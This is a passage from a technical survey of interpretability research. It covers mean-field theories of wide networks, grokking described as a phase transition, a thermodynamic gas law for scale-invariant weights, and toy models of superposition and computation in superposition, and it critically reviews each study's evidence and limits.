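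Vaintrob and his colleague Lauren Greenspan tested this loop in *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a task with two input numbers. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so they could plot it as a point on a plane, and the points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze the network and trained 2,048 new neurons against it. Each new neuron started from random weights and trained alone, on the difference between the target and the finished network's output. Together, the new neurons formed a cloud that looked the same as the original, and the network made from them had a very similar loss.

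Neurons trained on the leftover error rebuild the whole network instead of fitting only that error. In mean-field theory, the leftover error keeps the original neurons in place by balancing the regularisation that pulls their weights towards zero. Removing one neuron from thousands barely changes this error, so a new neuron trains under almost the same conditions as an original one and ends up somewhere in the same cloud.

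Vaintrob and Greenspan also tried a background from a network that behaved more like a Gaussian process. The new neurons did not line up with the cloud that produced the background. So single neurons trained against a finished network don't always match its cloud.

The experiment clearly demonstrates self-consistency, but on a very easy case. The data were unlimited, and the network had only one hidden layer, for which the theory is simplest. The evidence that the clouds match is mainly visual, and the post gives no numerical values for the two losses.

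### Independent neurons that work together

Vaintrob argues, against a common objection, that a theory of independent neurons can describe an algorithm in which many neurons cooperate, because the neurons are independent only once the background is fixed. He compares this to an economy in which people choose jobs. Two bakers may never coordinate, but both respond to the same demand for bread, and they form a supply chain with millers and farmers.

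In this picture, every neuron in a hidden layer has a role, and the weight between two neurons depends only on their roles, apart from random variation. If the network is learning a circuit of logic gates, each gate can be a role, and neurons with that role take input from neurons whose roles are the gates that feed into it. The number of neurons is unlimited, but the number of roles depends on the training data. An explanation of the network would therefore describe the roles rather than individual neurons, since neurons with the same role are interchangeable.

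The parallel-circuits model requires the circuits' evidence to be independent, not their weights. In the mean-field model, two neurons are independent if, given the background, knowing the weights of one gives no information about the weights of the other. Two neurons with the same function can meet this condition and still carry identical evidence, like two copies of one circuit.

### Grokking as condensation

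Rubin and colleagues used the self-consistency loop to describe grokking as a phase transition, like the condensation of water vapour. They trained networks with one hidden layer using squared error, weight decay and added random noise until the networks' statistics stopped changing. The theory describes this final state, so it treats grokking mainly as a result of changing the amount of data, the noise or the width, rather than as a process over time.

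Compressing water vapour raises its pressure until droplets form. If all the vapour turned to liquid at once, the pressure would drop and droplets would no longer be favourable, so only some of it condenses, and vapour and droplets coexist over a range of volumes. In the network, a droplet corresponds to a neuron that has learned a useful feature. The remaining error pushes neurons to learn the feature, but each one that does reduces the error and weakens the push on the rest. As a result, over some range of conditions, a fraction of the neurons have the feature and the others remain random.

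For modular addition, the symmetry of the task reduces the whole loop to one unknown number. Suppose the neurons' responses line up with the target with average strength q, and the noise has strength s. The network then learns a share q/(q + s) of the target and leaves a share

e = s/(q + s).

Now consider one neuron and one frequency, and let Φ be the squared strength of that frequency in the neuron's input weights. The probability of finding a given Φ is proportional to e raised to minus the cost (here e is the usual mathematical constant), and the cost has the form

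p × (Φ − u e² Φ² + γΦ³/3),

where e is again the remaining error, u grows as the noise falls, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights. The first term is ordinary weight decay. The second rewards the neuron for reducing the error. It contains Φ² because a neuron helps only if it has the frequency in its weights for both of the numbers to be added.

For small Φ, the first term is larger than the second, so a small amount of the frequency raises the expression in brackets. A large amount can lower it once u is large enough. The expression therefore has two minima, one at zero and one at a substantial Φ, and neurons gather at one or the other. The factor p greatly magnifies the effect of small differences on the probability. With p = 401, a difference of 0.1 inside the brackets changes the probability by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

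When the second low point becomes as low as the first, some neurons move to it. The remaining error then falls, which reduces the reward and keeps the two points nearly level. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for 1,000 neurons and p = 401. As they reduced the noise, the mixed state began at a noise strength of 0.227 and ended at 0.175, and the remaining error fell by about 30% over that range. Below 0.175, the neurons that had adopted the frequency dominated.

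At the second low point, the weights follow the cosine waves that researchers had found in trained networks. Vaintrob and Greenspan say we could have derived the Fourier mechanism from the theory even if nobody had reverse-engineered it. They call the theory a complete explanation of the modular-addition network and say that experiments have confirmed it to extremely high precision.

The second claim is too strong. Rubin and colleagues didn't train any networks on modular addition for this paper, but they found their solution consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. They chose the extra penalty in the formula because it keeps the frequencies separate, though they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one. The theory also assumes that the network trains on the entire addition table, which leaves no unseen questions. In this part of the work, "grokking" means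 a sudden drop in error as the noise falls.

The researchers trained the networks on a different task, learning a target with a linear part and a smaller cubic part from 150 random input numbers. They trained about 200 networks, each with 700 neurons and 3,000 examples, and repeated this at other sizes. When they reduced the noise below about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part, and some neurons aligned with the direction that the target depends on. Before the transition, the measured distribution of neurons agreed well with the theory, and the agreement improved with size. The agreement was worse close to the transition, as expected in a finite system. A Gaussian process would have needed about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

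To connect this with delayed generalisation, they trained 50 more networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples. With 700 neurons, the test loss stayed high for a long time, then dropped sharply, as in ordinary grokking. In this setup the narrower networks learned the cubic part better, because the term that rewards useful features is inversely proportional to the width. The experiment gives direct evidence that the transition can accompany late generalisation, but only for the cubic task.

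Varma and colleagues explained grokking with two circuits that compete under weight decay. Condensation is a similar idea at the level of single neurons, since each neuron either learns a useful feature and incurs a larger weight penalty, or doesn't learn it. But the neurons without the feature (the vapour) don't correspond to a memorising circuit, because in the theory of the final state they only fluctuate around zero.

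### Width, depth and local structure

Because no real network is infinitely wide, Vaintrob and Greenspan think it only makes sense to ask whether a particular mechanism in a real model resembles the lazy or the mean-field limit, not whether the whole model is in one regime or the other. In their view, networks that classify handwritten digits behave somewhat like Gaussian processes, while the circuits for modular addition match the mean-field limit.

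The assumption about width fails most clearly when a circuit depends on one neuron, or on a few that each do something different. Removing such a neuron changes the output greatly, and there is no population to average over. Vaintrob considers this a real limit of the theory, because researchers have found neurons in vision models that seem to specialise in this way.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, try to include specialised neurons without solving the full equations. They allow each neuron to follow one of three patterns:

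- it stays random, as in a Gaussian process
- its weights remain Gaussian but vary more in a useful direction
- it specialises, so that its response settles around one feature

They then estimate which combination of patterns is most likely to make a random network fit the target. This also gives an estimate of how much data the network needs. The number of examples must be at least roughly proportional to minus the logarithm of the chance that a random network matches the target before training. If that chance is e^(−1000), the network needs on the order of 1,000 examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise.

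The paper tests these estimates on networks with two and three layers, convolutional networks and attention heads. The method is deliberately rough and predicts how the required data grow with the width or the input size, not the exact number of examples. But a researcher can do the calculation with pen and paper, whereas exact theories of feature learning usually need heavy numerical work and apply mostly to shallow networks.

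Depth is a problem for the exact theory because the neurons in each layer respond to what the neighbouring layers have learned, so the backgrounds of all the layers depend on one another. Vaintrob and Greenspan expect the model to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. The bounds in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem grow so fast with depth that Vaintrob calls them "horrible" for deep networks, although they can be practical for two or three layers. He and Hänni believe an extra assumption about how smoothly the network responds to its inputs would remove this dependence on depth, but they haven't proved it.

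A theorist can also let the depth go to infinity. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to do this for networks that add each layer's output to a running total. If each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/depth, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer. If it shrinks as 1/√depth, the total moves more like a particle pushed at random. The two choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic transformers, and nobody yet knows which limit is more useful.

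Finally, a part may depend on particular neighbours instead of the average, as in an Ising magnet. On a square grid, each particle interacts with only four others, and the mean-field formula puts the critical temperature about 76% too high. If the particles form a single line, the formula still predicts a critical temperature, but the magnet has no magnetisation above absolute zero. The formula becomes exact for a very large magnet in which every particle interacts equally with every other.

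Neural networks are a favourable case in this respect, because a neuron usually receives input from every neuron in the layer below. Dense connections don't guarantee success, because training can give a few of them nearly all the weight, and the neuron then depends on those particular inputs.

Most of these results also concern Bayesian learning or training with added noise, which are easier to analyse than ordinary training. A version of mean-field theory exists for gradient descent, which often produces structures similar to those from Bayesian or noisy training. But a theory of the final state cannot predict how long a network will take to reach it, and Nguyen and Reddy found that differences in this time can determine which circuit a network learns.

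### Many circuits in one wide network

The mean-field and parallel-circuits models may describe the same network at different scales. Vaintrob suggests that a large network could consist of many small circuits, each simple enough that the network's width is effectively infinite relative to it. A theorist could then describe each circuit with its own mean-field model.

The circuits would still affect one another because they share a limited weight norm. This regularises each small circuit much more strongly than if the network were learning nothing else. Vaintrob thinks the stronger regularisation could even make each circuit behave as if it had mean-field scaling, although the network as a whole has the scaling that would normally make it lazy.

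This is a conjecture, and he doesn't expect it to be the full story, but it includes an interaction that the basic parallel-circuits model ignores. Two circuits could carry independent evidence and add their log-odds correctly while each limits how strong the other can become. Ablating one circuit in a trained network wouldn't reveal this, because the remaining weights stay fixed. A researcher would have to continue training after the ablation and see whether the other circuit grew.

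### The weights as an ideal gas

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues took the comparison with an ideal gas more literally and applied it to weights instead of neurons or circuits. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), they derived a law with the form of the ideal gas law for networks that have trained for a long time at a constant learning rate.

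It applies to scale-invariant networks, whose output stays the same if we multiply all the weights by the same positive number. Many modern networks are partly scale-invariant because they contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them and so cancel the effect of, say, doubling the weights just before them. The researchers modified their networks so that all the trainable weights had this property. Such a network cannot inflate its logits by scaling up its weights, as the networks in the grokking experiments did.

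The d weights form a vector of length r. Only the vector's direction affects the output, but its length still affects training. A step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one, and the gradient is also smaller for a long vector, in proportion to 1/r. The direction therefore changes as if the learning rate were η/r², where η is the actual learning rate.

Two effects determine the length. The first comes from noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient differs at random from the gradient for the full dataset. In a scale-invariant network the gradient is always at right angles to the arrow, because changing the length alone has no effect on the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, every such step makes the arrow longer. If the noise has variance σ² in each direction when r is 1, it adds

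η²σ²(d − 1)/r²

to r² at each step. There are d − 1 directions at right angles to the arrow, which is where that factor comes from.

The second effect is weight decay. With strength λ, it shortens the arrow by a fraction ηλ at each step, which removes about 2ηλr² from r². The length settles when the two effects balance:

2ηλr² = η²σ²(d − 1)/r².

Dividing both sides by 4η gives

λ × r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 × ησ²/(2r²).

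This has the form PV = RT if we define the quantities as follows.

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Pressure, P | Weight decay, λ |
| Volume, V | Half the squared norm of the weights, r²/2 |
| Temperature, T | ησ²/(2r²) |
| Gas constant, R | (d − 1)/2 |

R takes the place of Nk in the version of the law given earlier, so it represents the amount of gas. The definition of temperature contains r, which training itself determines. Solving the balance for r gives

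r = [ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)]^(1/4) and T = √[ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))].

A researcher who keeps the learning rate fixed therefore sets the temperature through the learning rate, the weight decay and the noise together.

Suppose the weight decay λ is sixteen times stronger, with the same learning rate and noise variance σ². The norm is proportional to λ^(−1/4), so it halves, and the volume falls to a quarter. The pressure is sixteen times higher, so PV is four times higher, and so is the temperature. The formula for T gives the same factor, since the square root of 16 is 4. A gas in a pump also heats up if the compression is too fast for the heat to escape.

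A researcher can compress the weights at a constant temperature by adjusting the learning rate during training so that η/r² stays fixed. Increasing the weight decay sixteenfold then cuts the norm to a quarter and the volume to a sixteenth, as Boyle's law predicts for a gas.

### Is it more than a change of names?

We can rearrange almost any balance between two effects into a product on each side, so the form of the equation is weak evidence for a link with thermodynamics. The paper makes a stronger claim about the weights once their statistics have stopped changing. The weights never come to rest, because the noise keeps moving them, but the probability of finding them in any given region settles down. If the noise is equally strong in every allowed direction, the settled distribution minimises

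U − TS + PV,

where U is the average loss and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. Physicists call this quantity the Gibbs energy, and a gas at fixed temperature and pressure minimises it too.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with three weights, where they could calculate the right answers exactly. At each setting, the observed state had the lowest, or very nearly the lowest, Gibbs energy of all the states they had measured. In this simulation, stronger weight decay raises the temperature, which makes the arrow's direction vary more, but it also shortens the arrow. The two effects on entropy cancel exactly in this example, so entropy depends only on the learning rate.

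For real networks they tested a consequence of the theory called a Maxwell relation:

∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2.

The left side is the effect on entropy of a small proportional increase in the learning rate, minus the effect of the same proportional increase in weight decay.

The network was a thin version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights, so the right side of the relation is 21,845.5. The researchers trained the network on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They estimated the entropy from 1,000 snapshots of the weights in each run and, because the estimates were noisy, fitted a smooth curve to them before calculating the two effects. After smoothing, the two sides of the relation differed by at most about 3%. The norm was also close to its predicted value, except when both the learning rate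 and the weight decay were large.

The 3% figure warrants some caution because a thousand snapshots are very few for estimating how weights spread in 43,692 dimensions, and the estimates are biased. The researchers assume that the bias is about the same in every run, so it cancels when they compare runs. The close agreement supports that assumption but doesn't test it separately.

The relation can also hold without the network minimising the Gibbs energy. Entropy has one part that depends on the direction of the weights and another that equals (d − 1) ln r. If the spread of directions depends only on the product of learning rate and weight decay, the first part cancels from the left side. The second part gives (d − 1)/2 as long as the norm is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4). The test therefore confirms only the scaling of the norm, together with a claim about what controls the spread of directions.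 The researchers couldn't test whether ResNet-18 minimises the Gibbs energy, because the noise in a real network is stronger in some directions than in others. The quantity that acts as the energy is then no longer the loss, and it has no known formula.

### Where constant noise fails

The theory assumes that σ² is the same in every run, but in ResNet-18 it varied, depending mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay. The researchers therefore measured σ² in each run and used it to calculate the temperature. This makes the prediction of the norm less impressive, since it can't be calculated in advance from the training settings alone. The Maxwell relation can still hold when σ² varies this way, because anything that depends only on that product cancels from the relation's left side.

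With strong weight decay, the changes in σ² were large enough to reverse the usual effect of the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, the temperature fell as the learning rate increased from 0.1 to about 0.32, then rose again at higher rates. The researchers suspect the weights had moved to a different region of the loss landscape. They suggest treating such a network as a real gas, with a correction factor for its departure from the ideal gas law.

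The norm was also larger than predicted when the learning rate and weight decay were both high. The calculation above includes only the noise in the gradient, but the average gradient is also at right angles to the arrow, so it lengthens the arrow a little at every step. With large steps, this effect is no longer negligible. A formula that includes it predicted the norm more accurately.

The choice of network also helped, because in a much larger network that can fit its training data perfectly, the noise fades as the loss approaches zero, and the weights may settle instead of wandering. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, and the theory doesn't yet cover optimisers such as Adam, which researchers commonly use to train language models.

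### A gas law with strong interactions

The total energy of an ideal gas is a sum with one term for each particle, because the particles don't interact. A neural network's loss doesn't split up by weight in this way, because the effect of changing one weight usually depends on many others, and in ResNet-18 these interactions are strong. The law still holds because its derivation uses only the noise variance, the weight decay and the fact that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Interactions can change which directions the weight vector tends to point in without changing the balance that sets its length.

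The success of this law is therefore not evidence for parallel circuits. Agreement with PV = RT suggests that the forces between molecules are weak in an ordinary gas, but it doesn't indicate whether the weights of a scale-invariant network, or the circuits they form, work independently.

The law also doesn't describe what the network computes. Its variables are the learning rate, weight decay, noise, number of weights and norm, which don't show which features the network uses. A network that recognises cats by their ears could have the same pressure, volume and temperature as one that has memorised every photograph. The law can still be useful for choosing a learning-rate schedule or understanding why weight decay changes the effective step size.

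## Models of shared space: superposition

In the parallel-circuits model, each circuit has its own part of the network. But a language model probably has to represent far more features than any of its layers has neurons, so its circuits have to share parts of the network. Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy model of this sharing. In their model, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes errors that a theorist can calculate.

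### Two features in one number

The model starts with a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of W expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the average of

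Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the network stores the number x₁ − x₂. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, it stores 0.8. Multiplying this by each weight gives 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so the network recovers both features exactly. If the second feature is 0.5 instead of 0, the network stores 0.3 and returns 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both.

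The network could instead reserve the dimension for the first feature and always output the average value of the second. If the two features are equally important and the shared version has no biases, the losses are as follows.

| How often each feature is non-zero | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
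| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing space is better than ignoring a feature once each feature is non-zero less than about 57% of the time. Ignoring a feature causes error whenever that feature occurs, but sharing causes error only when both features occur together, which quickly becomes very unlikely as they become rarer.

The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of the same number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

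Larger versions behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. Sharing started with the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones.

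### Five features in a plane

If five equally important features are rare enough, a network with two dimensions arranges them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Directions two steps apart overlap by cos 144°, or about −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, and the directions have length 1, multiplying by WᵀW gives

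1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, but the two neighbours still appear to be slightly active.

A negative bias can remove these false signals, but it also weakens the true one. Longer directions compensate for this. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with a value of 1 comes back as exactly 1, and its neighbours come back as 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 comes back as only 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes back as 0. Trained networks use a slight negative bias as a compromise.

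For inputs with a single active feature and no bias, the pentagon's average squared error is 0.064. The error is 0.067 for two opposite pairs with the fifth feature ignored, and 0.2 for only two features stored at right angles. The pentagon's small advantage over the two pairs helps explain what happened when Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer. The pentagon only stretched at first, but past a certain point it abruptly collapsed into two pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

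Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. It is 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at these and a few other values, such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. They suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Built-in assumptions

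The researchers chose several properties of the model themselves:

- The features are known, because they are the network's inputs. Nobody has such a list for a language model.
- The features are rare. The researchers set how rare, and this largely determines whether superposition appears.
- In the basic version, the features occur independently. When some features tended to occur together, the network preferred to put them at right angles, and it preferred to overlap features that seldom occurred together. In a photograph classifier, features for ears and noses might therefore be nearly perpendicular to each other but overlap with features for windows and doors.
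- The task is to reproduce the input. A layer in a real network only has to pass on what later layers use.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They were much less certain about the geometry and how it develops during training.

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and stores two features at right angles, with each feature's direction at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features and by whether one decoder can recover them, without referring to neurons.

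That definition is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers must first find the features. They often use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the language model uses the autoencoder's directions.

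Superposition might also help explain scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls as networks grow. Shi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others for this idea. In the simplest version of the argument, interference between features causes most of the loss. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width would halve the loss. In the quantization model described earlier, loss falls instead because larger networks acquire more pieces of knowledge. We can't tell from a falling loss alone whether a larger network has learned more features or stores the same ones with less interference.

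### Interference weights

In the pentagon, WᵀW contains the effective weight from every input feature to every output feature. A network with five dimensions could have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The weights of 0.31 and −0.81 exist only because five directions have to fit into a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

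A larger interference weight does not always do more harm. In the pentagon, when only one feature is active, a weight of −0.81 has no effect because the ReLU removes the negative output, while a weight of 0.31 causes an error if there is no bias. Rare features are usually active alone, so for them the smaller weight does more harm.

Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a more realistic model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the features also influence one another. Some real weights in this model were no larger than some interference weights, so ignoring small weights would not have separated the two. One definition they propose counts a weight as interference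 if removing it does not raise the loss.

Turner, Wu and Batson applied this definition to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They calculated the direct effect of every token, position and recovered feature on the others and on the logits, which expanded the model to about 331 million "virtual" weights.

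One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The model has no normalisation step, so the logit for "E" is exactly the sum of contributions from the current token, the attention heads and the MLP. Alone, each of these three paths gives its highest score to a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). "E" gets the highest total because all three paths score it fairly highly.

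The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit favours "utions", which would continue the word as "ACETYLCHOLINutions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths usually outweigh it, and it affects the output about a thousand times less than the most important weights from the same token do. As far as Turner and colleagues know, nobody had previously identified an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

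They found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. What they call effectiveness, how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities on real text, separated them better than size did. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each part of the model the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, there were still both helpful and harmful weights.

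Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million weights, many more than the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter for interference would not make this description of the model short. The researchers suspect they need a better set of features, in which most of the weights between them would be unnecessary.

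These results confirm an important prediction of the toy model in a real, though very small, language model. They also show why researchers cannot find circuits just by reading off the largest weights.

### Many small circuits in one network

Storing features is useful only if the network can compute with them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the features were rare enough, the networks used the same neurons for several features.

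Bushnaq and Mendel extended this idea from single functions to whole circuits in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They asked how many small networks could fit into one large network if only k of them are active on any input. Suppose each small network has m neurons per layer and a residual stream d numbers wide, and the large one has M neurons and a residual stream of width D. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the large network can hold about

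MD / (kmd)

small networks. With m = d = 10, M = D = 10,000 and k = 10, this comes to 100,000. If each neuron could belong to only one small network, there would be room for just 1,000. The limit is therefore set by the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons.

In this construction, each neuron of a small network corresponds to a group of neurons in the large one, and each large neuron belongs to many groups. If a few neurons in a group respond to the wrong small network, the group's average is still nearly right. The small networks also use overlapping directions in the residual stream, so each one picks up some noise from the others. This noise is the larger source of error, and it grows with the square root of both the number of small networks and the number active at once.

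The original calculation contained a mistake. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that the errors in the first construction grow too much over several layers, and that a slightly different construction fixes this. According to an edit to the original post, the mistake doesn't change the post's main conclusions much.

The construction proves that sharing is possible in principle, but doesn't show that training produces it. Bushnaq and Mendel think real networks probably don't work exactly this way, and their calculation leaves out correlations between circuits. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing the features can take as few as log m′. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need about 3,700 neurons to compute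 but only 14 dimensions to store, so a network may run out of neurons for computing features long before it runs out of space to store them.

### Independent theories and interference

In Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, the residual stream at each layer is

A = E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_T a_T + δ,

where T is the number of small networks, a₁ is what the first would compute alone, E₁ places that result in the shared space, and δ is the interference. This gives a concrete form to Vaintrob's proposal that superposed components behave as independent theories joined by an interference term. A theorist would first analyse each circuit as if it were alone, perhaps with its own mean-field model, and then add the interference as a correction.

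The method is useful only if the correction stays small. The mistake in the first post illustrates the danger, because the interference was acceptable after one layer but became too large over several.

The interference δ is different from the interaction term J, which depends only on how the circuits' evidence is related. Two circuits with a J of zero can still disturb each other if they share neurons, so an interaction in an ablation test doesn't show that J is non-zero.

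### One circuit for every pair

Hand-built constructions don't show what training will find. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which Vaintrob co-wrote, introduced a task called Universal-AND. The inputs are m switches, only a few of which are on at once. For every pair of switches, the network must be able to report whether both are on. With 100 switches, there are 4,950 pairs.

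In one theoretical solution, each neuron takes input from only a small random selection of switches. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task and found a different solution. In his main setting, with 1,000 neurons and three switches on at a time, every neuron took input from every switch, with one of two weights. The weights were typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the switches and −0.25 for the rest, with no obvious pattern in which switches had which weight.

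For any pair of switches, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and all other switches off, the neurons in each group respond as follows.

| First switch, second switch | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Off, on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| On, off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
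| On, on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise. A different combination of the same four groups gives exclusive-or, which no sum of two circuits that each read one input can produce. Other switches that are on add noise, but the network reduces it by averaging over many neurons in each group. Every neuron therefore contributes to all 4,950 answers.

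Newgas estimates that, with s switches on and d neurons, the variance of this noise is proportional to s²/d. In the sparse theoretical solution it falls only as 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, so the dense solution is better when few switches are on. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network didn't give each pair its own neuron even when it had enough neurons to do so. When ten or more switches were on, some networks, mostly those with few neurons, didn't compute the AND function and instead output roughly 0.4 for each switch in the pair that was on.

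Looking for circuits by searching for a small set of important connections can fail, because this network has no such set. But the exact solution may be specific to the task. Newgas obtained a similar pattern when he left the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout. As an alternative interpretation, he suggests that if a network stores rare features in sufficiently random directions, a later layer can read out any logical combination of them with some error. Newgas also limited the number of neurons but not the number of parameters, and the networks were helped a great deal by the readout, which had about 10 million weights in the main setting.

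### The wrong mechanism

The network in one influential toy model did not compute in superposition, although it seemed to. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 rare features with values between −1 and 1. A residual connection carried x to the output, so the neurons apparently only had to supply the 100 ReLUs.

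A network that computes one ReLU perfectly with each of its 50 neurons and ignores the other 50 features has a loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They were cautious about interpreting it because they suspected that the solution depended less on the features being rare than true computation in superposition would.

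The residual connection explained this. To make the features harder to find, the researchers had represented them by fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the connection carried each feature to its own output along with small positive and negative amounts of all the others. The neurons had to correct these errors as well as compute the ReLUs.

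Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the whole network is equivalent to a single layer of 50 neurons trained to output

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The loss of 0.083 applies only when M is zero, so Braun and colleagues had compared the network with a baseline for a different task.

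To check this, Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and trained the network again. It no longer beat the baseline on rare features. A network that really computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons should have kept its advantage, since the ReLU part of the task hadn't changed.

They also replaced M with random numbers of different sizes. The loss fell as the numbers got larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03. By coincidence, the overlaps in the original network were almost exactly this size.

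Braun and colleagues had suggested that the mixing merely helped training find a good solution. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing to train it without mixing. Its loss immediately rose to the baseline, so the mixing was necessary for the low loss itself.

The weights suggest that the network instead mostly read and wrote the 50 combinations of features that M amplifies most, rather than the other 50. Mixing makes some combinations matter more than others, so a network with 50 neurons can reduce its loss by concentrating on the most important ones. Without mixing, no combination matters more than another. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from M alone, without training. These beat the baseline for some sizes of M but didn't match the trained network's loss, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

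When a first version of this analysis appeared on LessWrong in 2025, one commenter suggested that squared error was the wrong loss for producing computation in superposition, and that a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily might work. For example, a network with an error of 0.71 on all 100 features has about the same total squared error as one with an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, the first network's loss is only half as large as the second's.

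Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, followed this suggestion, which their forum post credits to Bushnaq. They removed the residual connection so that mixing could no longer help. When trained on squared error, the network still computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a solution that computes only half of them. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

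The evidence for sharing is much stronger here. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's largest output was always the second feature. They then rebuilt the network from its list of combinations and three adjustable numbers, and the rebuilt version's loss was only 13% higher than the original's. The network also made every active output a little too small, which limits how much an active feature disturbs the outputs of inactive features that share its neurons.

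Computation in superposition therefore depends on the loss as well as on rare features and a shortage of neurons. The experiments did not test cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the new network for the original model's purpose, which was to test methods that split a network's weights into meaningful components against a known solution.

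## Judging how far a toy model can be trusted

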